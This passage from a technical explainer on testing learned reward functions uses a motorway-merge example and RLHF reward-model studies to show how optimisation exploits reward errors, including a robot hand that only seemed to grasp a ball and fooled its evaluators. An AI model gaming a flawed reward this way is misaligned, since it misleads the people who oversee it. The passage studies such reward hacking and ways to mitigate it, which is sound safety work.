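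None of these distances can test whether a utility matches passengers' true reward, because nobody knows that reward. They are useful in simulations, where researchers choose the true reward, and for comparing candidates with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. A large group is weak evidence if all the methods used the same features, because they would share any mistake that a missing feature causes.

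The penalty model isn't a sum of step rewards, so EPIC, DARD and STARC do not apply to it directly. A developer can instead calculate the correlation between two models' utilities over a set of drives that start in the same state. For the lower-weight and penalty models, it is 0.999 over the original four drives and 0.93 with F included. The lower correlation shows that the models disagree, but only the passengers' choice between F and A can show which is wrong.

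## Does a utility that passes these tests stay right when it is optimised?

Suppose a planner can choose among 10,000 simulated merges. In ten of them, the car waits on the slip road until the motorway is empty, and passengers value these at 0. The other 9,990 have true utilities evenly spaced between 0 and 10. The learned utility is correct for all 9,990, but it scores the ten waiting merges at 11.

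Only 0.2% of random pairs include a waiting car, so the learned utility orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. A test with 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of missing the waiting cars altogether. But a planner that takes the highest-scoring drive always picks one of them. Its policy regret, the true utility lost by the behaviour finally chosen, is 10, the most anyone could lose. (The regret in the choice models was different, since it measured the decisions within one clip.)

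A planner that searches less thoroughly does better. In best-of-n sampling, a computer draws n drives at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest learned utility.

| Drives sampled | Chance of picking a waiting car | Average learned utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
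| 1,000 | 63% | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 11.0 | 0.0 |

Searching beyond about 30 drives makes the result worse, but the learned utility keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) reports the same pattern across a wide range of environments and rewards, where optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowered the true one.

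### When a small error guarantees a small regret

A low average error limits policy regret only if the test covers the behaviour that the optimised system will produce. Let ε be the average size of the learned utility's error over the test drives. Suppose that neither the chosen policy nor the truly best one produces any drive more than K times as often as the test does. Then:

1. For either policy, the average error over its own drives is at most Kε.
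2. The learned utility therefore overrates the chosen policy by at most Kε, and underrates the best one by at most Kε.
3. The chosen policy has the higher learned utility, so its true utility can be at most 2Kε lower.

policy regret ≤ 2Kε

In the merge example, the average error is 10 × 11 / 10,000 = 0.011. A planner that always picks the same drive produces it 10,000 times as often as random sampling would, so K is 10,000 and the bound is 220. This bound is useless, because no planner can lose more than 10. If the planner instead has to choose evenly among the 1,000 highest-scoring drives, K is 10 and the bound is 0.22. Its actual regret relative to the best planner under the same restriction is 0.09.

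So for a given K, a small enough error guarantees a small regret, but no fixed error is small enough for every K. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) sums this up in its subtitle, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Held-out accuracy has the same limitation because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the held-out pairs come from one distribution and the optimised policy produces another.

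Gleave and colleagues prove a similar bound for their EPIC distance between two rewards:

policy regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the distance between the learned and true rewards, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and γ is the discount factor. K now compares how often the two optimal policies take each step with how often that step appears in the collection used to measure the distance. The version above assumes a finite number of states and actions. It holds even in environments where nobody has tested the reward, as long as K is large enough there.

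The guarantee can be extremely loose. If the collection covers every conceivable step equally, K can be as large as the number of such steps, which is 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is then 64 million times the distance times the size of the reward. Because a bound in units of reward can exceed the largest possible loss, the guarantee is compatible with the proof by Skalse and colleagues that EPIC does not limit the share of the achievable return someone could lose.

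A large distance doesn't guarantee large regret, either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy is then equally good, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

For best-of-n sampling, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that a large n overfits to the reward model's errors on responses that the original model rarely gives. In general, the guaranteed regret shrinks only in proportion to the reward model's error to the power of two thirds, so cutting the error to an eighth would cut the guaranteed regret only to a quarter.

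### Errors that training never reaches

The planner in the merge example can inspect all 10,000 drives, but most training methods cannot. Policy gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, adjust the probabilities of things the model already does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves for a simplified model that wrong rewards have almost no effect on this training if they are given to outputs that are very unlikely at the start. A car that at first waits on the slip road once in a million merges might never learn to do it more often.

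This protection weakens as training continues. In their theorem, the starting probability that counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The same utility can therefore be safe in one training run and fail with a longer run or a more thorough search.

### Do test scores predict what training produces?

The best evidence comes from reward models for chatbots. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after reversing a different share of the answers for each. They treated each model as the true reward and each of the other nine as a learned reward. For each of the 90 resulting pairs, they optimised a chatbot for the learned reward and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward it achieved.

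Reward models with higher accuracy tended to lead to policies with lower regret. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy gradient method. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regrets.

The effect of optimisation depends partly on where the errors are. Wen and colleagues consider a simple case in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, with both the true reward and the noise normally distributed. Half of any gain in the learned reward is then real at an accuracy of 75%, and about 90% of it is real at an accuracy of 90%. Optimisation raises the true reward by less than the learned reward, but does no harm. In the merge example, the errors are all at the top of the ranking, so optimisation does a great deal of harm even at an accuracy of 99.8%. In the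 experiments, the true reward hardly fell in some cases as optimisation increased, and clearly fell in others with similar accuracy.

For PPO, accuracy predicted regret better when each test pair contained a very good response and a middling one. Testing with five responses to each prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.67. Expected calibration error barely predicted regret, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

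*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may mislead when the test responses differ substantially from those the chatbot gives during training. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on responses from the chatbot about to be trained, but those responses came from before training, so they could not include the kinds of response that training would later make common.

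Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable result for accuracy in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They trained nine copies of the same chatbot, each with a different reward model. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena then compared the copies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.77 with the chatbots' ratings, and the best single predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier human comparisons. Scoring each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts raised the correlation to 0.80, which suggests that training exploits weak spots.

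With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Four of the nine chatbots ended with slightly lower ratings than the original chatbot, although the differences were within the margin of error. The training also optimised only mildly against the reward models. Each one picked better and worse responses from a fixed set that the original chatbot had written, so it never had to score the new responses that its own training encouraged.

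Frick and colleagues also report that rank correlations predicted almost nothing. Those correlations measured how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall, rather than individual responses. When Wen and colleagues ranked five responses to the same prompt, Kendall's tau predicted regret about as well as accuracy did.

A larger study found the same contrast between gentle and aggressive optimisation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. They then trained chatbots by PPO with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 did almost equally well. Some of the highest scorers did much worse because they were built on a different base model from the chatbot or trained on different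 prompts.

In 2026, several studies found weaker correlations. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. They also tested a version of accuracy that does not count a mistake if the worse response still scores below the language model's average, since training usually makes such responses less likely. This version usually predicted the results better, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* compared three benchmarks and found Spearman correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between benchmark scores and the results of best-of-n and PPO.

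In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with each of two reward models that explain their choices in writing. A third AI model checked whether the explanations matched a reference explanation.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three benchmarks | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% |
| Correct choices with a wrong explanation | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |
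| Chatbot after training | Improved | Collapsed |

Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated with the chatbots' later performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of choices that were both correct and correctly explained correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison puts accuracy at some disadvantage, since there were few models and their accuracies on one benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation from which to predict performance. A driving utility doesn't write explanations, but a developer can similarly check whether it ranks the right drive higher because of the right attribute.

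Robotics researchers had already seen the same problem. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) learned rewards from videos of three simulated robots pushing blocks into a goal area. They then used these rewards to train a fourth robot of a different shape. They tested each learned reward on 400 runs by the fourth robot, using a formula to calculate the true reward.

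| How the reward was learned | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered correctly | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning videos of similar quality | 0.52 | 71% | Good |
| Aligning videos of mixed quality | 0.61 | 75% | Failed |
| Recognising images of the goal | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |

Of the three rewards, the one with the lowest agreement worked best for training. The reward learned from mixed videos probably scored the final moments of every run highly, even when the run failed. Mattson and colleagues note that a reward can correlate strongly with the true one and still be wrong about a small but critical set of situations.

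### Optimise, look at the result, and ask again

The usual remedy is to bring people back after the optimisation:

1. Optimise a policy for the learned utility.
2. Show people the drives it produces, alongside ordinary ones.
3. Add their answers to the data and refit the utility.
4. Repeat until people stop finding the new drives worse.

This directs people's attention to the errors that optimisation exploits. In the merge example, five drives chosen by best-of-1,000 sampling would include at least one with a waiting car more than 99% of the time, whereas 500 random pairs would include none 37% of the time.

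Refitting works only if the model can represent what people object to. The original merge model scores only gap and braking, so it cannot rank the waiting car below the ordinary merges without rewarding short gaps or hard braking. The developer would have to add a feature, such as the time the merge takes. With that feature, a few answers about one waiting car could correct the scores of all ten.

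Each round requires more training and more answers. Training a large language model this way can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Frick, Li and colleagues in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. Even if people watch 100 random drives by the trained car in the final round and object to none, as many as 3% of its drives could still be objectionable.

A bad result doesn't prove that the utility is wrong, because the training may have failed. Shang and colleagues show this with a simulation in which the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, training on the true reward stalled at that output. Training on a false reward, which gave the mediocre output −1, led straight to the best one, so a developer who judged the rewards by these results would have rejected the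 correct one.

If people dislike how a trained car drives, comparing the learned utility of its drives with that of a drive they like can show whether the training or the utility is at fault. If the drive they like scores higher, the training failed to find behaviour with a higher utility. If the car's drives score higher, the utility is wrong.

A good result can also mislead, because the training may have been too weak to find the errors or the agent may not have needed the part of the utility that is wrong. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, shows that rewards learned alongside one agent can fail when researchers reuse them to train a new agent from scratch. A likely reason is that people's answers corrected the mistakes the first agent made, and the new agent makes different ones. Retraining from several random starting points is therefore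 a stronger test than checking the original agent again.

People also cannot correct errors they do not notice. The evaluators who approved of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball would approve of it again in every round. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is generally both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together. For a car, a partly independent check would be to measure things that passengers cannot measure from a video, such as the exact gap to the lorry behind.

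### Limits on optimisation and estimates of uncertainty

A developer can also restrict how far the optimisation goes. Karwowski proposes a rule for stopping training early and proves that it avoids the fall in true reward. Another method is to penalise a policy for behaving differently from a trusted one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a penalty that ensures the policy's score is never higher than its true improvement over the trusted policy. The penalty depends on how strongly the learned and true rewards correlate, which a developer would have to estimate.

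Such limits lead to worse drives when the utility is right. If the merge planner has to choose at random, with equal probability, among the 1,000 highest-scoring drives, it averages 9.4 instead of the 10 it could reach with a perfect utility. A looser limit can fail to prevent the worst result. Choosing among the top 100 gives an average of 9.0, but choosing among the top ten gives 0, because the car waits in all ten. The developer can't tell from the learned utility where to set the limit, so they have to ask people about drives chosen under several limits.

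Uncertainty estimates allow a more selective approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the training signal wherever the reward is likely to be wrong. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for using such an ensemble. Suppose five utilities each overrate ten drives, chosen independently at random from the 10,000. If the planner uses the lowest of the five scores for each drive, it overrates a drive only when all five utilities do, which will almost never happen.

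But utilities built on the same features share their mistakes, so five that measure only gap and braking would all give the waiting car a high score. Limiting optimisation still helps, because a planner that chose uniformly at random from the top 1,000 drives would pick a waiting car only 1% of the time.
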